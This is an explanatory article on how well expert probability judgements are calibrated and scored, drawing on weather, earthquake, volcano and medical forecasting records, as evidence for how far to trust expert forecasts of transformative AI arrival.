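# Calibration of Expert Probability Judgements and Its Use for AI Timelines

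## What calibration is and how it is measured

A probability judgement is a person's numerical estimate of how likely an event is, such as a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a doctor's 40% chance that a patient will survive the year. Researchers have been comparing such estimates with what happened since at least 1906. They usually look for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

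Survey organisers now ask experts on artificial intelligence (AI) for the same kind of number. The surveys concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did, though each survey uses some narrower stand-in. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives, and an expert gives one by stating how likely arrival is by each of a series of years. Suppose a panel gives a 20% probability of transformative AI by some date. A government setting a preparedness target, a stated level of readiness to be reached by a stated date, would presumably choose a different target if the probability were 2% or 60%, so it needs a reason to rely on the panel's number.

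The simplest justification for trusting a panel's 20% forecast would be a record of many such forecasts in which about one in five of the events happened. No panel can have such a record for transformative AI, which can arrive for the first time only once, so the evidence has to come from other questions and other fields. Interpreting that evidence requires a few measures and a standard for good performance.

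### Ways for a probability to go wrong

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) treats a probability as a degree of belief. On that view, there is no correct probability to compare with a forecaster's 70%, only the fact of whether the event happens. If it doesn't, the 70% may still have been sensible, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. But if someone gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them prove true, the judgements are poorly calibrated.

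A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, but it can be weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. If transformative AI arrives by the panel's date, a rival who had said 80% gave that outcome four times the probability the panel did, and deserves somewhat more trust afterwards. The evidence is not much stronger when an expert gives probabilities for several dates, such as 10% by one year, 20% by a later one and 50% by a later one still, because a single arrival date settles all three forecasts.

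Miscalibration can take the form of overconfidence, underconfidence or directional bias. Overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, or ranges that are too narrow, and underconfidence is the reverse. Someone whose "80%" events happen 70% of the time is overconfident, and someone whose "80%" events happen 95% of the time is underconfident. Directional bias means erring mostly one way, for example by expecting events too late. It is distinct from the other two because an expert's ranges can be the right width and still all be a decade too late.

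A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. If it rains on 22% of days in a town, a forecaster who says 22% every morning is calibrated but does not show which days are more likely to be rainy. This 22% is the base rate, how often an event of the given kind happens in general. The forecaster lacks resolution, the degree to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

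### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure that takes in both calibration and resolution is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one, and anybody can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

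The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$. Her expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p=q$.

The same algebra takes the score apart. As *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) recounts, Sanders first split it into two components, one of which divides again to give the three-part version now in use; Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, published that version in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability $p_k$ into one group. Let $w_k$ be the group's share of all forecasts and $q_k$ the frequency with which the event happened in it. The group's average score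 is then $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$, exactly as above, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Write $\bar y$ for the base rate over all the forecasts. Averaged over the groups, the second piece equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the spread of the group frequencies around $\bar y$, and so:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability here is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. Resolution is the variance of the group frequencies, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$, and uncertainty is the remaining term, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$.

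The term "reliability" is confusingly named, because it measures calibration error and a large value is bad. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot change it. It is largest when the events happen half the time.

Uncertainty is also the score that a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate of the sample, which makes it a natural benchmark. The skill score compares the two:

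$$\text{skill score} = 1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{reference score}}$$

With the base rate as the reference, the Brier skill score equals resolution minus reliability, all divided by uncertainty. A score of zero means that the expert added nothing to the base rate, and a negative score means that users would have done better with the base rate alone. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) likewise says that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

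### Ten forecasts by hand

In a ten-day example, three of the first five days and one of the last five are wet. Four forecasters each use one probability of rain for the first five days and one for the last five.

| Forecaster | First five days (3 wet) | Last five days (1 wet) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
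| Ben | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 80% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Dan | 40% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 |

Ana forecasts the base rate, a 40% chance of rain, every day. Her squared error is 0.36 on each of the four wet days and 0.16 on each of the six dry days, for a total of 2.40, or an average of 0.24 a day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

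Ben's squared errors total 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 for the first five days and 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 for the last five, an average of 0.20 per day. He is as well calibrated as Ana, but he knows something about which days will be wet.

Cleo and Dan know as much as Ben. Cleo is overconfident, giving 80% where 60% was right and 0% where 20% was right, and this cancels the entire gain in score from her knowledge. Dan has a directional bias, with both figures 20 points too low. He gets the same score and reliability term as Cleo, so a reader can't tell from either number which fault a forecaster has. Comparing the average forecast with the base rate shows the difference. Cleo's average is 40%, which is correct, and Dan's is 20%. This matters to a planner because Dan's error is corrected by raising every figure, and Cleo's by moving her figures towards the middle.

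### Calibration curves and ranges

A calibration curve shows the pattern of errors. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a researcher collects many probabilities for questions whose answers are known or soon will be, sorts them into bands such as 60–69%, and plots the share of events in each band that happened against the band's average stated probability. Perfectly calibrated judgements fall on the diagonal. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, because events given low probabilities happen more often than stated and events given high probabilities happen less often. Directional bias puts the whole curve above or below the diagonal. Each band needs many outcomes for its point to be reliable.

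Many expert judgements, including AI timelines, concern a quantity, such as a temperature or the year of an event, and the expert gives a range with a probability attached. A 90% range should contain the truth nine times in ten. If it is a central range, the truth should fall below it about as often as above it. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In the experiments Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values lay outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

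Weather forecasters did much better in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973), in which four forecasters in Denver predicted each day's high and low temperatures. Two gave ranges for fixed probabilities. Their 50% ranges contained the observed temperature 60 times out of 132, or 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time. The temperature fell below the 50% ranges 26% of the time and above them 29% of the time, so there was little directional bias. The other two gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width. For 5-degree Fahrenheit ranges, they gave an average probability of 60% and were right 46% of the time. For 9-degree ranges, they gave 80% and were right 66% of the time.

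Only two people used each method, so the difference in overconfidence may come from the people rather than the form of the question. The four were experienced, averaging 26 years of weather forecasting and nearly six of stating probabilities, according to Murphy and Winkler (1974) in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*.

### The weather forecasters' record

Weather forecasters are the usual standard of good calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had weighted by how confident he was in each. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the predictions he had marked "almost certain" came true, as did 93.8% of those he had given normal weight and 78.7% of those he had marked "doubtful".

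The early American studies they review found poorer calibration. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts, and their probabilities were too high over most of the scale. The reviewers suspected hedging, since the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than a failure to predict it. A 1962 study of 4,138 forecasts found the usual pattern of overconfidence, with low probabilities too low and high probabilities too high.

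The National Weather Service, then called the Weather Bureau, began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. The classic result comes from its forecasts for April 1967 to March 1968. In more than 16,800 forecasts for the period just after the forecast was issued, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. For the third and most distant period, the average gap was 5 points. Murphy attributed the improvement over earlier studies to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to the use of real forecasts made on the job, since some of the earlier forecasts came from experiments. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

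In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked almost 13 million rain forecasts by the Weather Service and two private companies against observations from 2008 to 2010. For October to March, the Service's skill scores were 0.47 one day ahead, 0.41 at two days and 0.33 at three. Skill fell almost entirely because resolution fell; calibration hardly depended on lead time. Bickel and colleagues saw no reason why it should, and the same applies to any long-range forecast. An expert who knows less about the far future can stay calibrated by moving their probabilities towards the base rate, though this lowers resolution.

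Eight and nine days out, The Weather Channel's forecasts had negative skill. The company also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it thought viewers would think it didn't know. But rain fell about 22% of the time in this sample, so a 50% forecast was informative. Likewise, how informative the AI panel's 20% is depends on what probability one would have given without the panel.

Even the Weather Service, the standard for good calibration, is not perfectly calibrated. Bickel and colleagues tested whether each stated probability differed from the observed frequency of rain by more than chance would allow, and most of the Service's April-to-September probabilities did. With some 248,000 forecasts for each lead time, the test picks up errors too small to matter to most users. The Service's three-day forecasts in those months were also too low on average, at 16%, while rain fell 22%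 of the time. Part of that gap is probably due to the study's method, because the Service often left out probabilities below 20% and the study counted those omissions as zero.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, say that weather forecasters have advantages other experts lack, namely detailed feedback, long practice in putting numbers on uncertainty, and a great deal of information, including the output of statistical models. Rain forecasters make a new forecast every day and learn the result within a day or so. Their forecasts don't affect the rain, so the result is a fair test of their judgement. By contrast, a waiter who expects a poor tip and therefore gives poor service can't learn from the poor tip whether his judgement was right, because he may have caused it.

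Feedback is also important in theory. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability should always expect to be calibrated if they learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast. Without feedback, and for events that look alike to the forecaster, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent of one another. In practice, however, feedback is not sufficient. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, judged the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people did, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention.

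The outcome also has to be clearly defined, which can be difficult even for rain. In a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant "precipitation" to include traces of less than a hundredth of an inch. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the same office's probabilities came out too high, too low or very well calibrated, depending on whether traces were counted and on the length of the forecast period.

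The base rate also has to stay stable. Seasonal outlooks for 1995–98, a period warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 reference years, had very low skill, although the temperature outlooks distinguished well between more and less likely outcomes at every lead time. Like Dan, these forecasters had real knowledge, but a shift in one direction cancelled its benefit.

Weather models explain only part of the forecasters' record. In another of their experiments, Murphy and Winkler had forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle give rain probabilities before and after seeing those produced by a computer. The computer scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle, and seeing its probabilities changed the forecasters' scores very little at either office. Four decades later, Novak, Bailey and colleagues found in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance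 at the Weather Prediction Center* that human forecasters still improved on the raw output of weather models.

Experts judging distant events get little feedback. When feedback is missing and the outcomes are far off, Wright and colleagues say, an analyst can only make sure that the judgements are coherent, that is, that they obey the rules of probability. A coherent timeline, for instance, never gives a lower probability of arrival by a later year than by an earlier one. The check is worth making because, they argue, an incoherent judge cannot be systematically well calibrated. But when they and their co-workers measured coherence and calibration in the same people, they found no relation between the two.

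## Earthquakes and volcanoes: official forecasts checked against what happened

Seismologists who forecast large earthquakes may wait decades to learn the result, unlike rain forecasters. But some official bodies issue forecasts on a schedule, and researchers have scored a few of them.

Earthquake forecasts differ in how much expert judgement they contain. Some are direct judgements, in which a panel looks at the data and decides where the danger is greatest. Others come from statistical models, which calculate rates from past earthquakes by a fixed rule. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, for example, assumes that any earthquake can trigger others. Hazard estimates give the chance that shaking at a site will exceed some level over a period of years, and they combine models with experts' views about which models to believe. These categories overlap. *Application and discussion of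 statistical seismology in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment studies* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) recommends the aftershock model as a basis for hazard maps of large urban areas. A model's good record does not show that the seismologists who use it have good judgement.

### China's yearly consultation

The longest-running official forecast relies mostly on judgement. China's earthquake agency, now the China Earthquake Administration, has organised an Annual Consultation on the Likelihood of Earthquakes since 1972. Around the turn of each year, specialists in seismicity, ground deformation, groundwater and the earth's magnetic and electric fields present anomalies they think may precede an earthquake. A panel of experts discards evidence it finds unreliable and marks "alert regions" for the coming year, each with an expected magnitude. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022),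 in *Time-Dependent Seismic Hazard Assessment Based on the Annual Consultation*, central and local governments use the result to reinforce structures, protect sites such as chemical plants and, above all, set the year's emergency budget. The agency keeps the report classified for three years.

In some years the panel has attached percentages, or words such as "most likely", to its regions. Usually, though, an alert means only that a strong earthquake is more likely inside the region than outside it. Without stated probabilities, researchers can't draw a calibration curve. They can check only the alerts' resolution, meaning whether they separate places that have earthquakes from places that don't.

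They usually do this with the R score:

$$R = \frac{\text{earthquakes inside alert regions}}{\text{all earthquakes}} - \frac{\text{area under alert}}{\text{total area}}$$

A panel that put the whole country under alert would include every earthquake in its alert area and score 1 − 1 = 0. Regions drawn at random also score about zero on average. A panel scores near 1 only if its alert regions are small and contain nearly all the earthquakes.

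The 2014 results show how the score works and how much it can depend on one borderline case. In a study area in southwest China, the panel had marked three regions covering 16% of the space, and four earthquakes above magnitude 6 struck. The Ludian and Kangding earthquakes fell inside the regions, and the Yingjiang earthquake fell outside. The Jinggu earthquake, the largest at 6.6, struck about 18 km outside a border, and officials called it "marginally predicted". Zhang and colleagues report a miss rate of one half, so they must have counted Jinggu as a miss, which gives an R of 0.50 − 0.16 = 0.34. Counting it as a hit would have raised R to 0.59. Scorers in Italy were stricter than those officials and counted the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, about 10 km outside an alert region, as a failure. Magnitudes cause similar disputes, because the panel's "about 7" has no agreed limits. The Wenchuan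 earthquake of 2008, which killed tens of thousands of people, is an undisputed miss for the consultation.

*An evaluation of Chinese annual earthquake predictions, 1990–1998* (Shi, Liu and Zhang, 2001) found an average R score of about 0.184. That is clearly above zero, but forecasters can beat zero just by knowing where earthquakes usually happen. If a tenth of a country has four tenths of its earthquakes, anyone who marks that tenth every year will score 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average while knowing nothing about the year ahead. Shi and colleagues calculated what a guesser would score by placing alerts at random but in proportion to the background seismicity, and got 0.123. So two thirds of the panel's score was available from a map of past earthquakes. The remaining 0.061 means that the panel caught about six more earthquakes in every hundred than a guesser with the same area under alert.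 Shi and colleagues concluded that earthquake prediction in China was "barely above a pure chance level".

Later scores are higher, at about 0.345 for 2000–2007 and 0.353 for 2005–2015, according to an appendix to the paper by Zhang and colleagues. The panel may have improved, but these averages come without a new figure for the background guess, so they could also reflect a run of years in which earthquakes struck the usual places.

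The gambling score builds the comparison with background seismicity into the scoring. In the version that Zhuang, Zechar and colleagues (2010) present in *Applications of the gambling score in evaluating earthquake predictions and forecasts*, forecasters bet points of reputation against a reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an earthquake in some region a probability $r$, and the forecaster bets one point that it will happen. If it doesn't, she loses the point. If it does, she wins $(1-r)/r$ points. The bet is fair, because if $r$ is correct her expected gain is

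$$r\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}-(1-r)=0$$

A correct alert wins one point where the reference probability is 50% and 19 points where it is 5%, so forecasters no longer gain an advantage by just marking the usual places.

Zhuang and Changsheng Jiang applied the score to the consultation in 2012. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the panel did somewhat better than random guessing, but its performance depended largely on the seismicity. They also cite a later objection that the score may underrate forecasts issued as alarms.

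The gambling score has a worse fault when forecasters state probabilities. One way to extend it is to let a forecaster who states $p$ bet $p$ of her point on an earthquake and $1-p$ on none. If she believes the chance is $q$, her expected gain is

$$\frac{qp}{r}+\frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{1-r}-1$$

which is a straight line in $p$, so the best bet is always at one end. A seismologist who believes the chance is 10% in a place where the reference is 5% does best by claiming 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because it is proper, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2022) makes propriety a condition for any effective score.

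China has been moving towards explicit probabilities. The agency adopted formal criteria for its regions in 2015, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Annual Earthquake Potential Consultation*, list the subjective effects of the panel discussion among the things that still need improvement. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a probability method in *Preliminary research on a probability-based medium term earthquake prediction*. It tests many forecasting techniques on the past five years of earthquakes, then combines those with the best R scores into a probability for each place. More than 80% of the earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above in mainland China in 2022 fell inside the resulting regions. But an R score also depends on how much of the country the regions cover, and an 80% hit rate would be excellent if they covered a tenth of it but worthless if they covered four fifths.

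### Parkfield: a narrow range from six earthquakes

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, calculated that the next one would come around January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either side. It came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after that range ended.

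This forecast is the closest that seismology comes to an AI timeline, since the experts gave a date and a range for one particular event. The date was a reasonable guess, but the range was a problem, and its width depended on how the two seismologists treated a single earthquake.

The gaps between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The 1934 earthquake came a decade early, and the next was then back on schedule, since the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are two normal gaps. Bakun and Lindh supposed that this stretch of fault normally breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and that a burst of smaller shocks had set it off too soon in 1934. On this account an earthquake can come early but never late. They left 1934 out and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

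$$T = 21.7\,n + 1836.2$$

Here $n$ is the earthquake's place in the sequence, so $n$ is 1 for 1857 and 6 for 1966. The line puts the seventh earthquake in 1988. The range is so narrow because the five dates lie very close to the line.

Keeping the 1934 earthquake barely changes the predicted date but greatly widens the range. Treating all five gaps as independent draws from a normal distribution gives a 95% range of about 22 years either side of 1988, which includes 2004.

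In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh call the significance of their range "extremely limited", since the calculation had only three degrees of freedom (five dates, less the two numbers needed to fix a line). The same note gives two other probabilities for an earthquake by the spring of 1993, 67% from a separate analysis of long-term probabilities and 31% on the assumption that earthquakes arrive at random at the average rate. The paper's summary contains neither figure, only the expectation of an earthquake before 1993. Official review did not widen the range. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council had already endorsed the method in 1984, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), where both men worked.

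Savage criticized the forecast before the period ended. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), he called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc and put the probability for 1985–1993 at about 60%, give or take 20 points. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993), he added that even if an earthquake occurred soon, there would be better explanations for it than the one behind the forecast. Roeloffs and Langbein, in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, also came to regard the 95% figure as oversimplified.

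| Basis of the forecast | Earthquake by about 1993 | No earthquake by then (what happened) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line without 1934 (Bakun and Lindh) | 95% | 5% |
| Long-term probabilities (Bakun and Lindh's note) | 67% | 33% |
| Less contrived forecast (Savage) | 60% | 40% |
| Random arrival at the average rate (Bakun and Lindh's note) | 31% | 69% |

The random-arrival figure gave what happened about 14 times the probability that the straight line did, which is some evidence in its favour.

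The forecast was partly right. The 2004 earthquake had a magnitude of 6.0, and the rupture stayed within the expected stretch of fault (Harris and Arrowsmith, *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, 2006). But the simple models of recurrence failed. One of them, which bases the waiting time on how far the fault slipped in the last earthquake, implied that the next was due long before 2004. The instruments that the USGS and others had installed to catch warning signs recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. Bakun himself, with new co-authors, took this as proof that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, 2005).

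Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake did not fulfil the prediction even belatedly, because it differed in character from the one described and a simple null hypothesis would also have predicted a similar earthquake. They also object that official hazard calculations later kept the idea of a characteristic, repeating earthquake but gave it more adjustable parameters, which makes it harder for any future earthquake to prove the idea wrong.

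### Montserrat: probabilities for the coming year

The experts who watched the Soufrière Hills volcano, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, had better conditions for learning. The volcano began erupting in July 1995 after 400 quiet years. It destroyed the main town, and in June 1997 a flow of hot gas and rock killed nineteen people. The island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. The British government, which is responsible for managing the volcanic risk there, relied on a panel of scientists from December 1997 and on its successor, the Scientific Advisory Committee, from 2003. The committee usually met every six months and used data from the island's observatory.

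Volcanologists had reason to want a formal procedure after 1976, when the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe evacuated people for several months ahead of an eruption that never developed, while scientists quarrelled in public. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, traces the Montserrat method to that episode and describes it as the first use of formal elicitation in a volcanic emergency. Experts gave their probabilities separately, and the organisers combined them using weights based on test questions.

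At a typical meeting, the committee considered 10 to 30 scenarios, such as an explosion, a sideways blast or a large collapse of the lava dome, and gave each a probability for the next 12 months. One question, shown in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), was how likely a return of flowing lava was to be the first significant development within a year, given current conditions. The combined answer was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%. Any significant event cancelled the outstanding probabilities because it changed the conditions they were based on, and the committee then had to make new ones.

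The organisers later used the Brier skill score to compare 110 of these probabilities with what the volcano did. Skill was positive for 84 of them (76%). Of the 75 forecasts about events that could threaten lives, 61 had positive skill. That is 81%, although *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) gives 83%. Of the other 35 forecasts, 66% had positive skill.

These results are encouraging but show less than a skill score usually does. Aspinall and Wadge scored each forecast separately and counted how many scores were above zero, so a narrow win over the reference forecast counts as much as a large one, and a confident mistake counts the same as a small one. The count also depends on the reference forecast, which they describe only as an "uninformed" baseline. If it was 50%, the committee's 34.1% for flowing lava would beat it if the lava stayed away, with a squared error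 of 0.12 against 0.25, and lose to it if the lava came, with an error of 0.43. Positive skill would then mean only that the committee had been on the right side of 50%, which is easy for rare events. The 110 forecasts are also not independent, because they all concern one volcano and the committee often made new 12-month forecasts when the old ones were only half over.

The 14 life-threatening scenarios without positive skill matter most to anyone planning an evacuation, but the two accounts do not name them. Aspinall notes that some were important and takes the result as a sign of caution, presumably because the committee gave high probabilities to dangerous events that then didn't happen. That would be a bias towards overestimating danger, which is fairly safe. Giving a low probability to a dangerous event that did happen would also produce negative skill, but Aspinall and Wadge report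 that no hazard took the scientists by surprise and none was larger than their scenarios allowed for.

The volcano has killed nobody since June 1997. Several later flows travelled far enough towards populated areas that they could easily have killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. Aspinall and Wadge say that few if any decisions to move the boundaries can be traced directly to specific advice from the committee, though most were in line with it.

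### How seismologists test models

A statistical model gives a number for every place, so there are no borders to argue about. The main programme for testing such models is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which grew out of a Californian project. According to Zhang and Zhang's (2021) account of its first ten years, *CSEP 1.0 工作理念及十年工作成就*, modellers from many countries submit forecasts under the same rules, and testing centres around the world score them against shared data.

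*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability in China* (Zhang, 2026) tested two models in the Chinese provinces of Yunnan and Sichuan. Both were built on data up to 2013 and forecast the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in every cell of a fine grid for 2014–2018. Both forecasts were consistent with the locations of the earthquakes that occurred, but only the model with the higher rates was consistent with their total number.

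Four earthquakes occurred in those five years, the same four that had tested the expert panel in 2014. If earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent events, four is compatible at the 5% level with any forecast total between about 1.1 and 10.2. A model could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still pass. This trial was also easier than a true forecast, because Zhang adapted the models after the earthquakes had happened, although the data fed into them stopped in 2013. The consultation's forecasts, though vague, are made in advance.

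Model tests show how well a fixed rule can forecast the same earthquakes. They provide only a point of comparison for judging how far to trust experts. For a fair comparison, the panel and the models would have to forecast the same cells, in the same form, over the same years.

### Hazard panels for nuclear sites

The engineers of a nuclear plant need to know how often shaking at the site will exceed what the plant can withstand. Hazard analysts add up the contributions of all the faults and other sources of earthquakes nearby:

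$$\lambda(a)=\sum_i \nu_i\,P(\text{shaking}>a \mid \text{earthquake on source } i)$$

Here $\lambda(a)$ is the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds level $a$, and $\nu_i$ is the yearly rate of earthquakes on source $i$. Experts disagree about the sources, the rates and how shaking fades with distance, so a panel lists the alternatives and gives each a weight, roughly its probability of being the right one. The final figure is the weighted average over all combinations. Aspinall describes procedures of this kind in which the experts discuss their reasons at length and an analyst then combines their answers by a simple rule, such as weighting every expert equally.

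The earthquake shaking that matters for a nuclear site may occur only once in 10,000 years. Suppose a panel estimates that rate, the true rate is once in 1,000 years, and the plant runs for 50 years without such shaking. That outcome had a probability of 99.5% under the panel's rate and 95% under the true rate, so the owners have learned almost nothing about whether the panel was wrong by a factor of ten.

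Pooling many sites helps a little. A hundred plants watched for 50 years give 5,000 site-years, in which we would expect half an event if the panels' estimates were right and five if they were all ten times too low. That could expose a gross error common to all the panels, but an error by a factor of two would still be too small to detect. The weights the panels gave to alternative models are even harder to check, because we never learn from an event which model was right.

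Analysts can check the components of a hazard estimate. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the shaking recorded at Parkfield in 2004 agreed with the standard formulas for how shaking weakens with distance, both in its typical size and in its spread. One station recorded more than twice the acceleration of gravity, among the highest values ever measured, which is a reason for hazard analysts not to cut off the extreme end of the range. Accurate components make a hazard estimate more credible, but they can't show that their weighted average is calibrated. Some panels' estimates are even harder to check. Aspinall describes a panel in Japan that helped model volcanic activity over the next 100,000 years, for use in choosing a site to store radioactive waste.

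We can learn very little about the calibration of individual seismologists from these records, even where the outcomes are known. The Chinese panel issues one set of alerts after its discussion, the Montserrat scores are for the committee's combined probabilities, and Parkfield is a single forecast. The forecasts show modest skill against a demanding reference, as in China (0.184 against 0.123), and uncertain skill against easier ones. Large earthquakes will always be too rare for this evidence to improve quickly. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 are much more frequent, and the members of the Chinese panel could build a usable record from them if each wrote down a probability for every region before the discussion began.

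## Medicine: doctors' probabilities for diagnosis, survival and epidemics

Doctors have far more outcomes to learn from than seismologists do. A family doctor may see dozens of patients with bad coughs in a winter, and a doctor who looks after dying patients usually finds out within months how long each of them lived. Their record is still mixed. Doctors tend to overestimate both the chance that a patient has a disease and how long a dying patient will live, so they are too pessimistic about diagnosis and too optimistic about survival.

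### Diagnosis

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted in 2009) studied doctors as they treated patients who might have pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they knew which symptoms were more informative, both when present and when absent, and they seemed to use base rates correctly. Like Dan in the rain example, they had real knowledge and a directional bias, though theirs was upward.

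Popular accounts of a pneumonia study, probably this one, give different figures. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* reports that about 15% of patients had pneumonia when the doctors had said 90%. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* gives 20% when the doctors had said 88% on average. Both gaps are around 70 points, but they apply only to the patients the doctors were surest about.

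Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave four written cases to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. They asked for the probability of disease in each case before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research. The table gives the practitioners' median answers, with the panel's figures in brackets.

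| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

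All twelve medians were too high. The errors would also have affected treatment, since 72.5% of the practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia even after a clear X-ray.

### How a wrong starting probability survives a test

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability after a test. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

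$$\text{odds after the test}=\text{odds before the test}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the share of people with the disease who get that result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. For chest X-rays for pneumonia, Morgan and colleagues use 2.57 for a positive result and 0.33 for a negative one.

Suppose one doctor starts at 80%, like the median practitioner, and a colleague starts at one third, which is within the panel's range. Their odds are 4 and 0.5. The X-ray is clear, so they calculate:

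$$4\times0.33=1.32,\quad \frac{1.32}{1+1.32}=57\%$$

$$0.5\times0.33=0.165,\quad \frac{0.165}{1+0.165}=14\%$$

Both doctors interpreted the X-ray correctly, but the first is still far too worried. Her odds were eight times her colleague's before the test and still are, because the X-ray multiplied both by the same number. A second clear X-ray, if independent of the first, would lower her probability to 30%, roughly where his began.

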